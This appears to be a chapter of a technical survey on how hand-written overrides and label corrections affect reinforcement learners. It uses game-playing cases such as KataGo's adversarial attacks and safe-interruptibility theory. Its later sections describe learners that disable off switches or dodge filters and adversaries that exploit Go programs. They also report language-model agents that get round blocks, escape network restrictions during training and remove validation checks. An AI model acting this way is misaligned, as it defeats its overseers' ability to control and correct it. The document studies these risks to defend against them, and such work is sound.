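| Move 70, Black has captured the rook | draw | draw |

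The rescorer acts after the game and changes only the label $z$. It replaces no move, so it is not an override either. Without the correction, the network would learn from this game that an extra rook is worth nothing at both move 40 and move 60.

Whether the correction is right depends on what the value is meant to describe. Suppose the program wins 70 percent of such endgames and draws the rest. At move 40 it can trade pieces to reach the endgame or keep the pieces on. Keeping them wins 80 percent of games and draws the rest. On the recorded results, trading is worth 0.7 and keeping the pieces 0.8, so the program avoids the endgame. On the corrected results, trading is worth 1, so the program trades. If it plays without the tables, the correction lowers its average score by 0.1 points per game. If it can consult them while playing, the correction raises its average score by 0.2.

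The value recorded for the ledge in the previous section had a similar problem, since it included rescues that would stop when the engineers removed the filter. The corrected value here includes a rescue that never happened, because it describes a player that follows the program's own moves until the tables apply and then plays perfectly. The label for move 40 is therefore not strictly the value of perfect play, because either side may have made a mistake between moves 40 and 60.

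Correcting the labels can still make sense for a program that will play without tables. If the program avoids rook endgames, it gets little practice in them and its success rate may stay at 70 percent, whereas seeking them out gives it many chances to improve. But a label of "win" at every step does not indicate how to make progress. The count of remaining moves may help with that.

Game results and perfect play disagree often enough for this choice to matter. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) checked the self-play games of fully trained programs against exact solvers. In Connect Four, a standard AlphaZero-style program reached 814 positions in which the player to move would lose against perfect play. That player still won from 117 of them (14 percent) because the opponent made a mistake. Training on such results would teach the network to predict how games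 between weak players end, and those predictions would become inaccurate once either player improved.

### How a rule for long games spoiled the labels

Hand-written code can also damage labels, as it did in a recent chess project. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program trained in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. In very long games, a rule in an earlier version of the training code reduced the search depth for late positions and left them out of the main training data. The rule was meant to save computing time and keep a few such games from dominating the data.

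The program therefore got almost no training in finishing a won game, and it searched too little to work out the win during play. Many games reached the maximum length without a result, and the code labeled each of these games with the value from its last shallow search. Those labels were unreliable, which made the network worse at finishing games, so even more games reached the limit. At the worst point, about one position in seven was excluded from training, 27 to 32 percent of games reached the limit, and more than a third of the stored positions had a label from an unfinished game.

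The rule did not replace any moves, so it was not an override, but it caused damage similar to that of a filter that keeps failures out of a robot's data. Braun notes that replacing the old data did not necessarily remove its influence, because the network trained on it was still generating new games.

Braun fixed the labels by running a full search at the point where the game stopped, and put the late positions back into training. The program learned to finish its games again, but he changed several other settings at about the same time and did not isolate the effect of each.

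Braun also compared the searched value with a hand-written estimate, the difference in material divided by 39. A rook is usually counted as 5 points, so this formula gives White only 0.13 in the rook endgame that the tables list as a certain win. He let some games continue past the cut-off to see how they ended. At an early stage of training, the squared error of the search's predictions was 0.444, against 0.491 for the material count. At a later stage, the errors were 0.193 and 0.388. Endgame tables are exact, so correcting labels with them adds knowledge, but a rough rule of thumb gives less accurate labels than the program's own search, and the gap grows as the program improves.

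Another rule in the same project shows how to check such code. To save time, the program resigns games that look lost and records them as losses, so the label is false if the position was not really lost. Braun therefore has the program play 20 percent of games to the end even when the rule would resign. From these games he estimates how often resigning would have given up a draw or a win, and he tightens the rule if the upper estimate exceeds 2.5 percent. An engineer could measure a robot filter's needless corrections in the same way, but only in a simulator, where ignoring a necessary correction does no damage.

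### Exact solvers as teachers of moves

Kong and colleagues corrected the policy target, the other half of the training signal. They worked with Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right, and whoever has to take the top left square loses. Exact solvers exist for both games on the boards they used.

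The method adds a third term to the loss, which raises the probability of moves that a solver rates as best. Self-play supplies the positions, but the solvers alone determine which moves the labels favour. The method does not change the search or the recorded results. As with the rescorer, the expert code influences training but never overrides a move.

The researchers trained each version three times and checked 60 complete games per version.

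| Game | Best moves, standard | Best moves, with solver labels | Perfect games, standard | Perfect games, with solver labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 95% | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 100% | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The perfect record on the larger Chomp board holds only for games from the normal starting position. In positions reached by random moves, the same programs chose a best move in 29 of 35 cases. Kong and colleagues suggest that the training made them brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches. A controller trained on a good filter's corrections could have the same weakness, since its training data would also come mainly from states that good actions lead to.

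Using solver labels for moves did not make game results more reliable as value labels. In Connect Four, the losing player went on to win 17 percent of lost positions with the solver labels and 14 percent without them. On the smaller Chomp board, the share rose from 3 percent without them to 14 percent with them. Combining the two kinds of correction might help, but Kong and colleagues did not try it. The method also has limited practical use, because anyone with a fast exact solver can let it play instead. They use the two games to diagnose what self-play fails to learn, and they regard exact play without a solver as the remaining problem.

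### Scripts that play part of the game

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game played between two teams of five heroes, and faced the world champions in 2019. Its network chose where the heroes moved and whom they attacked, but scripts handled several other decisions throughout training and in the matches. One script bought equipment, following a fixed list for each hero and restocking supplies such as healing items. Another controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. Scripts also decided which items a hero kept ready for use and the order in which it improved its abilities.

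These scripts do not override the network, because it never outputs purchases or courier routes. They are part of the game the network is trained on, like the filter in a filtered environment, but they do not turn different proposed actions into the same executed action, as a filter can. The network receives the next item on the shopping list as an input, so its actions can take the purchase into account. The list still limits the network's skill, because training with a poor list optimizes play with poor equipment.

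OpenAI's developers gave mostly practical reasons for keeping some actions scripted. They started with a few learned actions and added more as the project went on. Each transfer from script to network raised how well the system could in principle play, but it took engineering work and could destabilise training. Sometimes the network quickly learned never to use a new action, so it never found the rare situations where the action helped. When the system reached superhuman play, several scripts remained, and the developers saw no reason to remove them.

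The developers removed the script for "buyback", which lets a player bring a dead hero back into the game. When they handed this decision to the network all at once, the network used buyback less well than the script had. Every player in the training games was now misusing buyback, so the network began to adapt its whole strategy to such games, and its overall skill dropped. The developers fixed this by letting the network control buyback in a small share of games at first and slowly raising the share to 100 percent. If skill fell along the way, they went back and tried a slower increase.

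In the buyback episode, the network came to depend on a hand-written script that had no safety purpose. It had learned to play well in games where the script made one decision competently, and it played worse when the script was removed. Unlike the docking controllers, it could keep training without the script, and the gradual handover preserved the rest of its skill while it learned to make that decision itself.

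The developers also protected the network against relying on the exact contents of the scripts. During training they randomly deleted and inserted items in the shopping lists and varied the order of ability improvements, to prepare the network for opponents who made different choices. Varying a safety filter in the same way could make a robot's controller less sensitive to the details of one filter, but the optimality theorem requires the filter to be fixed.

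### Removing unlikely moves

DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces from the other. Good play involves bluffing, so the program has to choose at random among several moves to keep opponents from working out its plans. But the function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities gives every move a probability above zero. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the trained program therefore occasionally made mistakes by choosing moves to which it had assigned very low probabilities.

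A program with a 1 percent chance of making a serious mistake on each move has a $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 percent, chance of making at least one in 200 moves. DeepNash reduces this risk by removing moves whose probability is too low and scaling up the probabilities of the others, as an action mask does. It can still bluff with the moves that remain.

This step is an override because it changes the policy's output before a move takes effect. Unlike a safety filter, it has no knowledge of the game. It relies on the network's own probabilities, so it cannot stop a bad move that the network strongly favours. Perolat and colleagues also use a few other techniques in matches to remove remaining obvious mistakes.

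The researchers apply the cut-off during play and also, together with a rounding of the probabilities, in a fine-tuning stage at the end of training, so the network adjusts to it before it plays a match. The finished program won 42 of 50 ranked games against human players on the Gravon platform, which placed it third in the site's rankings. Because those games tested the whole system, they do not show how much the cut-off contributed.

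### A passing rule for KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these studies, is the most detailed case of a hand-written patch used alongside retraining. The first flaw concerned passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and in computer games a fixed procedure then counts the points. An empty area scores only if a single colour borders it, and the procedure removes stones only if they are certain to be captured whatever their owner's opponent does.

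Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary secured one corner, placed a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo, far ahead by human standards, passed too. Under the computer rules, those stones kept most of KataGo's area from counting, so the adversary won. Training the adversary took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Some Go players objected that this was not a real weakness, since human players would have agreed that KataGo had won.

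The researchers stopped the attack by adding a rule, without retraining the network. *Cyclic attack* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that the rule forbids KataGo to pass until it has no legal moves left outside its own territory. The rule is an override in the strict sense, because it blocks a move that the network would have chosen.

They then continued training the adversary against the patched program, without training KataGo itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when its search reached a position where KataGo was to play, the search used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The researchers began with weak versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

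The adversary found a second and deeper flaw. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group. KataGo's network rated such a ring as almost impossible to capture. The adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside and captured it, and KataGo's evaluation changed only when it was too late. The adversary was otherwise a poor player that lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur player, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer.

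### Retraining against the cyclic attack

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to remove the weakness through training. From December 2022, he started about 0.1 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The project page *Early adversarial training* reports that a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94 percent of games even without search. After further training, however, the adversary won 47 percent of games against the same network with 4,096 visits per move, a level well above human strength. The adversary had moved the ring from the corner to the middle of one side.

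Wu added more positions, including some from newer attacks, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) trained new adversaries against the later networks. The table lists the results for KataGo's official networks.

| KataGo network | Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
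| 2022 | none | cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | passing rule | cyclic | 4,096 | 96% |
| 2022 | none | cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | cyclic positions in training | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | more positions | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | more positions | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | more positions | gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | positions from the newer attacks added | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

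In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, expecting to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented the recapture and brought a dead group of the adversary's back to life. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more. Pelrine could reproduce it only against KataGo with a single visit per move, but *Positional adversarial training* records that he won with the latest cyclic attack at 4,096 visits, after two failed attempts.

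Every new network in the table often lost to an adversary trained against it. The rise from 47 to 65 percent between May and December 2023 does not mean that KataGo got worse, because the researchers trained a new adversary for each network, and these adversaries may have differed in strength.

Tseng and colleagues also tested two defences of their own. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns improving for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary, a far larger share than in Wu's training. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, though only 4 percent at 4,096.

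The second defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might explain its trouble with large rings. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A retrained cyclic adversary won 78 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits. The researchers consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that attacks a ring correctly.

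The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. About 17 months of training on cyclic positions had not removed the weakness by then. The tests do not show how KataGo's current networks would fare.

### What a patch can fix and what training can fix

The passing rule worked because the flaw involved one action and a condition that a program can check on the board, regardless of how the opponent reached the position. The cyclic flaw is a wrong judgement about which groups can survive. It affects dozens of ordinary-looking moves before the capture, so forbidding any single move would not prevent it. A routine that searches for whether a group can live might help. Cazenave proposed such routines for Go programs in general, but none of these experiments tested one against the cyclic attack.

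The patch left the network's judgement unchanged. KataGo would pass too early again if the rule were removed, and even with the rule it was almost as vulnerable to the cyclic attack as before. The similar win rates of 96 and 97 percent also rule out the patch as the cause of the second flaw. The rule blocked the easy way to win, so the adversary found a harder one. Saunders and colleagues' Atari learner found a gap in its Blocker in much the same way, but it did the searching itself.

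Retraining changed the network's judgement, but only narrowly. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. But the networks had to learn each variation of the attack separately, whereas a human player who can answer one can answer them all, because the later attacks are, to a human, small variations on the first. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many variations it could learn from.

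The KataGo case is weaker evidence on whether patching or training is better in general. The hand-written rule was used only against the passing attack and retraining only against the cyclic attack, so the two remedies were never compared on the same flaw. The harder flaw might have defeated both. The tests also used an adversary with unlimited practice against a fixed opponent, whereas most machines don't face an adversary searching for their weaknesses.

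The case also does not show what happens when a network trains with a hand-written rule in place, because the researchers added the passing rule after the network had finished training. If the rule had been there from the start, KataGo would have had no games in which it lost by passing early, and it might have come to depend on the rule.

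## Whether the learner comes to resist the override

The program that got round KataGo's passing rule was an opponent the researchers had trained to beat KataGo. A learner can also get round its own override without anyone intending it. Training makes actions more likely when they raise the expected reward. If being overridden lowers the reward, training reinforces whatever keeps the override from acting, which may be a safer proposal or an action that switches the override off.

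The main argument for keeping overrides out of the training signal altogether is that the learner may come to resist them. This argument comes from work on off switches and human supervisors, but the same mathematics applies to hand-written overrides.

### A robot that stops going outside

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, and it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, even without counting the walk. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the engineers wanted it to carry boxes whenever it could.

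This robot only avoids the place where people interrupt it. If it could also disable the shutdown button, for a penalty of 0.1 per box, carrying would earn 0.9, and the same learning process would favour disabling the button.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and that only the interruptions distort it. They therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy instead of a change in its environment. In the terms used here, the learner stores the executed action, as if it had chosen that action itself. In state $s$, the override calls for an interruption with probability $I(s)$ and then acts according to its own policy $\pi_{\text{INT}}$. The learner obeys the call with probability $\theta_t$, so the executed action follows

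$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

A learner is safely interruptible if its policy $\pi$ eventually does as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. This has to hold for every possible $I$ and $\pi_{\text{INT}}$, under some schedule in which $\theta_t$ rises to 1. In symbols,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}(s_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)\big] = 0,$$

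where the states $s_t$ are those that the interrupted learner reaches, and both values assume that no further interruption will come. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero. The warehouse robot would meet the definition if it still went out for boxes after a thousand shutdowns in the rain.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats this as part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

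### One overridden step under three learning rules

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that some learners fail the test. The states can be pictured as a corridor and a workshop. In the corridor, a robot can stay for a reward of 0.9 or enter the workshop for a reward of 1. In the workshop, working earns 1, but an override may force the robot to stand still and earn 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

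Without the override, the robot can earn 1 at every step, so both states are worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. Entering the workshop is worth 2, and staying in the corridor for one more step is worth $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$. In the workshop, working is worth 2 and standing still is worth $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

Suppose the learner has these correct values. It enters the workshop, and the override makes it stand still. The learner updates its value for entering, moving that value a tenth of the way to the target.

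| Rule | Next action used in the target | Target | New value of entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best one in the table: working | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | the executed one: standing still | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Safe Sarsa | one drawn from the learner's own policy: working | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |

After three such steps, Sarsa's value for entering is about 1.86, below the 1.9 for staying, so the robot stops entering the workshop. Q-learning is unaffected because its target never uses the action that the override forced. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa, a small modification of Sarsa, is also protected because its target uses a next action drawn from its own policy instead of the executed one. That action is occasionally exploratory, but exploration fades over time.

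Sarsa fails the test because it learns the value of its behaviour with the override included, not because it miscalculates. If the override acts at least half the time, a robot that enters the workshop can expect at most 1.75, while one that stays in the corridor forever gets $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$.

Q-learning's protection also depends on which action the learner records. If it stored the action it proposed instead of the one executed, the tuple would pair working with a reward of 0. Q-learning would then learn a low value for working in the workshop, and it too could end up staying in the corridor.

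### What the proof asks of exploration

Q-learning here trains on executed actions and does not filter the next action. Earlier, this combination inflated the value of driving at 3 because the critic had no data on blocked speeds. Orseau and Armstrong rule out such inflation in their proof by requiring the learner to execute every action in every state infinitely often.

An override that always acts in some state makes that impossible. This is why $\theta_t$ starts below 1. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, on the $n$-th visit to a state the learner explores with probability $1/\sqrt n$ and obeys the override with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt n$. If there are two actions, the chance of executing a given one through exploration is then at least

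$$\tfrac12 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt n} = \frac{1}{2n}.$$

These chances add up to infinity, but very slowly. They guarantee about five tries on average in the first 10,000 visits and about seven in the first million. The learner is certain to ignore the override on its first visit, but has a 10% chance of ignoring it on its hundredth and a 1% chance on its ten-thousandth.

Ignoring a few shutdowns in the rain does little harm, but a filter meant to prevent crashes is inadequate if it lets through one in ten unsafe actions. The proof also assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it does not apply where damage can be permanent. The proof therefore suits overrides that prevent inconvenience better than overrides that prevent disaster, unless the learner trains in a simulator.

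The other conditions are standard in convergence proofs: a finite table of values, bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. Orseau and Armstrong also treat an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a program could generate, though no computer could run the agent itself. With a slower schedule, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker, average sense, which they offer as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down. They don't know whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safely interruptible.

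### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to almost any override. Their modified-action decision process is an ordinary decision process with one extra function,

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. Without an override, it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. For an action mask, it is the rescaled probability given earlier. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who checks what the policy would do in one situation before allowing it to act in another.

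They distinguish two incentives a learner might have to avoid an override. An adversarial state incentive is a reason to steer towards states where the override restricts the learner less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive is a reason to change the policy so that the override does not act in the present state, for example by looking harmless to an inspector.

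Which incentive a learner has depends on what its update is trying to satisfy.

| Algorithm | What the update uses | Response to the override |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best next action | ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | a next action drawn from the policy | ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | the next action that took effect | avoids states where it expects overrides, but ignores an override of its current action |
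| Evolution strategies | the total reward of whole episodes | changes anything that raises the reward |

Virtual Sarsa works like Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. Both are on-policy, so whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict whether it ignores overrides, contrary to what earlier experimenters had suspected.

Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and keep the changes that increase reward. They make no assumption about how the reward came about, so they find the policy that gets the most reward with the override in place, however it does so.

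Empirical Sarsa may never settle on a policy. Suppose a learner can take a reward of 2 and stop, take −2 and stop, or take 1 and choose again. An override turns the third option into the second, but only when the policy is certain to choose the third. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the policy always chooses the first option, the third is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, so the policy switches to it. Once the policy is certain to choose the third option, the override turns the next choice into the second option. The third option's value then drops to $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, and the policy switches back to the first.

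### A supervisor that checks the policy in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment with a flawed reward. The learner first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10 percent of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Whenever the learner enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the learner to abort, with a penalty of 3.

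All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the same behaviour. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, forced to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, forced to abort | 0.6 |
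| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | reality | completes the task | completes the task | 1.8 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw even though the supervisor stopped them nearly every time. Empirical Sarsa moved to the unsupervised place. Evolution strategies needed far more training data but found a policy that behaves well in simulation, giving up a reward of 1 there, and exploits the flaw in reality.

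Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms are the most desirable because their behaviour makes the flawed reward obvious to the supervisor. That argument depends on a supervisor watching the system. In an unattended system, a learner that constantly triggers the override earns little reward.

They also ran two grid-world tasks. In one, a robot on its way to a goal has a 50 percent chance of being permanently stopped at a certain point, unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the robot can drink whisky on its way for a small reward, but random moves then replace 90 percent of its actions.

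| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

No algorithm did the right thing in both tasks. One that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also doesn't account for the loss of control that whisky causes. The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is less firm than it looks in the table, because individual runs switched between the two strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to keeping the learning rate constant for that task.

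Engineers can get both right by choosing, for each kind of change, whether to record the executed or the proposed action. If the learner stores executed actions when the off switch interrupts it and proposed actions after the whisky, Q-learning ignores the interruption and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it fails for the supervisor in the simulation task, which looks at what the policy would do in another state.

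Most of the robots described in earlier sections learned with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and these results do not settle how such methods respond to an override. In a further test with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, the override favoured actions to which the policy gave low probability. Evolution strategies learned to prefer the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa kept choosing the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, split its choices between the two better actions and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

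The answer is clearer for an ordinary safety filter. A policy-gradient learner that stores the actions it proposes, as PPO must, is learning in the filtered environment. Like evolution strategies, it therefore optimizes reward with the filter in place, so training favors avoiding overrides whenever they lower reward.

### Overrides on other learners

When several learners share an environment, an override on one of them can change what the others learn. Suppose car B follows car A. At each step, B earns 0.6 for keeping its distance and 1 for following closely, or −4 if it is following closely when A brakes suddenly. If A brakes suddenly on 5 percent of steps, following closely earns an average of $0.95 - 0.2 = 0.75$ per step, so B follows closely.

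Now an override brakes car A on another 15 percent of steps, chosen at random. A brakes on about 19 percent of steps in total, so following closely is worth only 0.04 and B learns to keep its distance. Storing B's executed actions does not help, because the override never changed them. Even Q-learning is affected, because A is part of B's environment.

One remedy is to give B's critic the action A executed as an extra input. The critic can then learn separate values for following closely when A drives on and when A brakes, and neither depends on how often the override acts. To choose its own action, B still needs to estimate how often A would brake without the override.

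Another remedy is to tell B when A was overridden and discard those steps. Car A then brakes on 5 percent of the remaining steps, and following closely is again worth 0.75. But this works only because the override acted at random. If it acted whenever an obstacle appeared, and A never braked otherwise, discarding the overridden steps would leave B with no record of A braking. B would value following closely at 1 and would run into A at the next obstacle. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories can also bias a single learner.

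### What a learner loses by ignoring its override

A learner that ignores interruptions does not plan for them. Suppose engineers stop a robot every night at 2 a.m. They want it to finish or secure its work beforehand, without resisting the stop. A safely interruptible robot would start a delicate ten-minute job at 1:55, because it acts as if nobody will stop it. Orseau and Armstrong list such scheduled interruptions as an open problem that may need a completely different solution.

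The loss is larger with a filter that stays on permanently. The optimality theorem for filtered training applies to a learner that takes the filter into account, whereas a learner that ignores the filter aims for the best policy in a world without one. The two learners agree if that policy is safe. In the speed example, a learner with data on crashes would propose a speed of 3 whether or not it took the filter into account. The learners disagree when an action that the filter blocks would earn more reward. If the reward does not penalise crashes, a learner that ignores the filter will keep proposing the highest speed, and the filter will always have to correct it.

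Safe interruptibility concerns only what an agent learns from the rewards that follow interruptions. The proofs do not cover the reasoning of an agent that can read its own source code or a description of its off switch, which could work out that the switch would interfere with its goals even if nobody had ever pressed it.

### Penalties reward silence from the override

A correction penalty deliberately makes the override part of the reward, which is the opposite of what Orseau and Armstrong recommend. The penalty teaches the learner to propose safe actions, but the learner also avoids the penalty when something other than a safe action keeps the override from activating.

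The table works out what a vehicle in the speed example would gain per step by disabling its filter.

| Situation | Reward with the filter | Reward without it | Gain from disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter, vehicle proposes 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Filter limit of 2, although 3 is safe | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward leaves out crashes, top speed 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Minor false alarms on 30% of steps, penalty of 0.5 each | 2.85 | 3 | 0.15 |

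Only the last gain comes from a penalty. In the second and third rows, the override stops the vehicle from earning reward, so the incentive to resist would remain even without the penalty. Removing that incentive would require either a learner that ignores the override or both a better filter and a better reward.

A penalty can also give an imperfect policy an incentive to disable the filter. Suppose the vehicle proposes 8 on one step in ten, with a fixed penalty of 0.5. It earns 2.95 per step with the filter. Without the filter, it would crash on those steps and average −7.3. But a vehicle trained only behind a working filter has never experienced a crash, so it may estimate that driving without the filter is worth 3 per step, which is more than the 2.95 it earns now.

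These incentives matter only if the learner can act on them. The speed filter checks only the true proposed speed, so the vehicle can avoid a penalty only by proposing a safe speed, 3 or less. A learner can avoid the override without proposing safe actions if it can affect the override itself or what the override observes. For example, a robot might block the filter's camera or move to a place where the camera does not recognise the danger.

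Saunders and colleagues' Atari learner had such an opening because it chose where its character stood and so controlled the images that the blocking network received. The points it gained by dying in a corner where the blocking failed are enough to explain why it went there, so the case does not show that the penalty caused the evasion. Many tries and a reward for the ones that weren't blocked were also enough for it to learn the evasion without any notion of an overseer.

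Engineers can reduce the conflict by separating the penalty from the override. If an independent checker that the learner can't tamper with examines the stored proposals after each episode, the learner can no longer avoid the penalty by disabling the filter. The checker then has to be better than the filter at recognising unsafe proposals, or the learner will find unsafe proposals that both miss.

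### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands to other software, for example to run code or open a web page. A network block or permission rule that refuses a command is an override. The command is the proposed action, and the refusal is the executed action.

Unlike Orseau and Armstrong's learner, these agents usually receive the refusal as a message, so it does not look like the model's own choice. The model can respond immediately, within the same task and without further training.

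Training can teach an agent either to respect a block or to try to get round it, depending on how attempts are scored. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and it meets a block it is supposed to respect. Stopping earns 0. If one in 50 attempts to get round the block lets the agent finish the task, trying earns 0.02 on average. Training on the result alone therefore favours trying, even though stopping carries no penalty. If a grader notices nine attempts in ten and replaces their result with −1, trying earns about −0.9 on average, so training favours stopping. However, the few successful attempts that the grader misses still earn 1, so training also favours whatever made them hard to notice.

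OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole task, because a check on single actions can approve every step of a forbidden plan.

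The incentive argument predicts this behaviour, but the behaviour does not establish its cause. OpenAI did not compare models trained with and without blocks. It attributes the behaviour to persistence, which also makes the model useful. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and a model that has forgotten a rule may break it without having learned to avoid overrides.

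*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI is improving its reward models, the networks that score behaviour during training, so that they detect and discourage unsafe actions in more kinds of task. OpenAI is also training against behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders, tools or oversight. This resembles a correction penalty that depends on what the agent tried to do. The post does not state whether a blocked command lowers the reward when the agent accepts the refusal and moves on. A penalty for every refusal would also give the agent an incentive to hide its commands from the filter.

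Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, graders should penalise attempts to hack the test environment, but automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*). If graders marked down suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to omit it and act the same way, leaving the people and programs that monitor the reasoning without that warning.

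Hiding the chain of thought from graders follows the same principle as safe interruptibility, because it protects a safeguard by keeping it out of the training signal. It is not an override, though, since it replaces no action. In earlier OpenAI training, graders saw the chain of thought by accident. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's own analysis of the consequences.

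Training may produce a model that tests its restrictions, so the restrictions have to hold during training. In September 2026, a model in training got past a network restriction and reached the live internet, and monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system to find gaps. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training than after release because it knows less about the model's behaviour at that stage.

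Like the speed filter, a working block hides what the agent would have done next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that safeguards that block actions limit what the company can learn about how models would act without them. Its tests for GPT-6.2 check, among other things, whether agents bypass explicit denials. In some tests, a second language model simulates the tools' responses, so the agent can issue commands and get responses without affecting a real system. Phan and colleagues similarly used simulated records for blocked actions, and in both cases the results depend on the simulation. Models can also notice that an environment is artificial and behave differently. In separate tests that use other AI agents to search for misbehaviour, OpenAI found models that had removed validation checks blocking their progress.

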